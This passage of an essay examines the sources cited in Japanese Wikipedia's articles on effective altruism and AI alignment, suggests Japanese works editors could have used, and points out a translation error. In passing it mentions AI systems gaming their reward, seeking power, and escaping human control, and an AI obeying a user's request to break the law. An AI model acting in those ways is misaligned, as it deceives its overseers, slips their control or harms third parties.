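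The translator did better with *Moral Machines*, by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. The note on it uses the title of the 2019 Japanese edition, ロボットに倫理を教える ("teaching ethics to robots"). That isn't a literal translation of the English title, so the translator had probably looked the book up. The footnote still gives only the Oxford University Press edition, with no Japanese publisher or page numbers.

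### How much of the effective altruism article comes from the movement

Five of the nine items in the March 2024 list come from the effective altruism movement or from MacAskill, one of its founders. He wrote four of them: a 2017 paper introducing effective altruism, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the history of the term, and the English and Japanese editions of *Doing Good Better*, which are listed separately. The fifth is a statement of principles by the Centre for Effective Altruism, which he co-founded. Only two items in the list are on the movement's own websites.

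The remaining four are the explanatory note on the term "effective altruists", articles in *The New Yorker* and *Vox*, and an explainer from IDEAS FOR GOOD, a Japanese web magazine about socially useful projects. The March 2024 version on Wikipedia has a section headed 批判 ("criticism"), but judging by their titles, none of the nine items is by a critic. Both American articles appeared on 8 August 2022, three months before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, so they don't cover the event that did most to damage the movement's reputation. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors.

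A later list, *効果的利他主義 (Japanese Wikipedia)*, stored in December 2024, sorts the references by website and so leaves out most books. It adds one site, *The Washington Post*. Either editors added it after March, or the March copy omits a note. Apart from archives, catalogues and a service that provides permanent links to papers, the December list has seven sites:

| Type of site | Sites |
| --- | --- |
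| The movement's own | Centre for Effective Altruism, Effective Altruism Forum |
| American news outlets | *The New Yorker*, *Vox*, *The Washington Post* |
| University journal host | Pacific University, for MacAskill's 2017 paper |
| Japanese web magazine | IDEAS FOR GOOD |

On this count, two of the seven sites belong to the movement, or three with the host of MacAskill's paper. That is a sizeable share, but where the article uses them matters more. The opening sentence uses MacAskill's paper and the Centre's principles to show what the movement believes. A movement's own statements are a good source for that, though they would be a poor source for whether its charities work.

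However, the opening sentence doesn't quite reproduce what it cites. In a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia's *Effective altruism*, the quoted definition is about working out how to benefit others "as much as possible". The Japanese definition mentions evidence, reason and action but omits "as much as possible", so it would fit almost any thoughtful charity. Effective altruism is distinctive because it compares ways of helping to find the best.

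The article's footnote to IDEAS FOR GOOD, one of its two Japanese sources, gives an access date of 12 November 2020, more than a year before the December 2021 date in the translated opening. An English article would be unlikely to cite a Japanese explainer, so a Japanese editor probably opened that page. Most likely, an earlier Japanese text existed and editors later added a translated opening, though somebody could have copied the footnote from another Japanese article. The nine notes contain the only clear sign in either list that an editor looked for sources in Japanese.

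### Japanese sources that editors could have used

Japanese writing on advanced AI was not hard to find in August 2023. In January 2015 the Information Processing Society of Japan, a professional body for computing, published a special feature on the singularity in its magazine. Masahiko Tsukamoto (2015) explained in *編集にあたって* ("On editing this issue") that the feature was about the world 30 to 50 years ahead and whether people would end up happier or unhappier. The first half contained explanatory articles, and in the second half AI researchers, philosophers and science fiction writers gave their views.

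One of the explanatory articles, *来たるべきシンギュラリティと超知能の驚異と脅威* (2014), whose official English title begins "Wonder and Horror", covers both the marvels and the threats of superintelligence. It is in Japanese and free to read, and it would have suited the section on existential risk. It had been out for more than eight years when the alignment translation appeared. The August 2023 text was already in Wikipedia's singularity category and cited an English book on the singularity by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan.

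A second example is *2045 年問題* (Matsuda, 2014), a paper from that year's conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. It discusses Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, which include a conscious AI by about 2029. Matsuda begins by arguing that human prosperity has depended on fossil fuels and minerals, and that these will run short within decades. The alignment article doesn't mention resource depletion, and contrasts the benefits of advanced AI with the danger of losing control of it. Both Japanese works would fit better in the singularity article, which may well cite them.

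Yoshinori Okamoto, a lawyer at a Tokyo firm, has written about alignment itself. Okamoto's preprint *法律学としての AI アライメント* ("AI alignment as legal science") cites a paper from 2024, so the translator could not have used it in August 2023. A paper on alignment and rights for AI that Okamoto presented in 2023 may also have come out after the translation. Two papers from 2017 and 2018 were available, but they are about intellectual property. The translator is therefore not at fault for leaving out Okamoto's work, but anyone updating the article could use it as a source.

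Citing Okamoto would add an argument missing from the 2023 text, which defines alignment as bringing AI into line with people's intended goals, preferences or ethical principles. Okamoto finds such definitions too narrow. If a user wants an AI to break the law and it obeys, this would count as success under a definition based on the user's intentions. Including ethics in the definition doesn't solve this, because many acts are illegal without being obviously unethical, which is why companies employ compliance departments.

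Ethics also changes without a clear date. Okamoto recalls asking someone, as a child, to stop smoking in a hospital waiting room, and a parent apologising for the rudeness. Hospitals provided ashtrays then. Nobody can say when smoking there became wrong, even though the date of a smoking ban is easy to look up.

Okamoto's definition therefore refers to "social norms", including legal ones. Okamoto proposes a component that checks an AI's output before release. For example, it would block a generated image that might be "similar", in the copyright-law sense, to one in the image generator's training data. Court rulings alone provide too few examples to train such a checker, so Okamoto also proposes paying the public for data. The legal point is serious whether or not this would work. By 2026 the English article had added "legal requirements" to its list of things an AI might be aligned with.

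### Is the research simply in English?

An editor could fairly reply that most alignment research is in English, so an accurate article has to cite English sources. Okamoto's reference list supports this, since six of its nine items are Okamoto's earlier papers and the other three are in English. The Wikipedia article also cites one of those three, the philosopher Iason Gabriel's 2020 paper on AI and values, to support five passages. According to the preprint, Japanese legal scholarship had not previously treated alignment as part of its field. Tsukamoto had similarly complained in 2015 that the idea of the singularity was fairly popular in the West and attracted large research budgets there, while in Japan few people knew of it and there was hardly any funding.

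The reply is convincing for the research papers and company pages, which are 73 of the 132 references. A Japanese editor explaining how a system games its reward, or how a goal learned in training goes wrong later, would have had little choice but to cite the English papers.

It works much less well for the other 59. The 24 news items are all from American, British or Canadian outlets, though the Japanese press also covered ChatGPT and the 2023 letter. The official documents come from the UN, China, Britain and the United States, and do not include the Japanese government's 2019 principles for human-centred AI. At least two of the cited books had Japanese editions. In all these cases an editor could have added a Japanese source beside the English one without losing accuracy.

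Japanese sources would also make the article easier to check. The translator dropped a "not" from one sentence, so that critics appear to call power-seeking unavoidable. The footnote to that sentence cites a column by the American writer Michael Shermer titled "Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet". Anyone who reads English can see from the title that something is wrong with the sentence, but the readers who most need a Japanese article are the least likely to notice.
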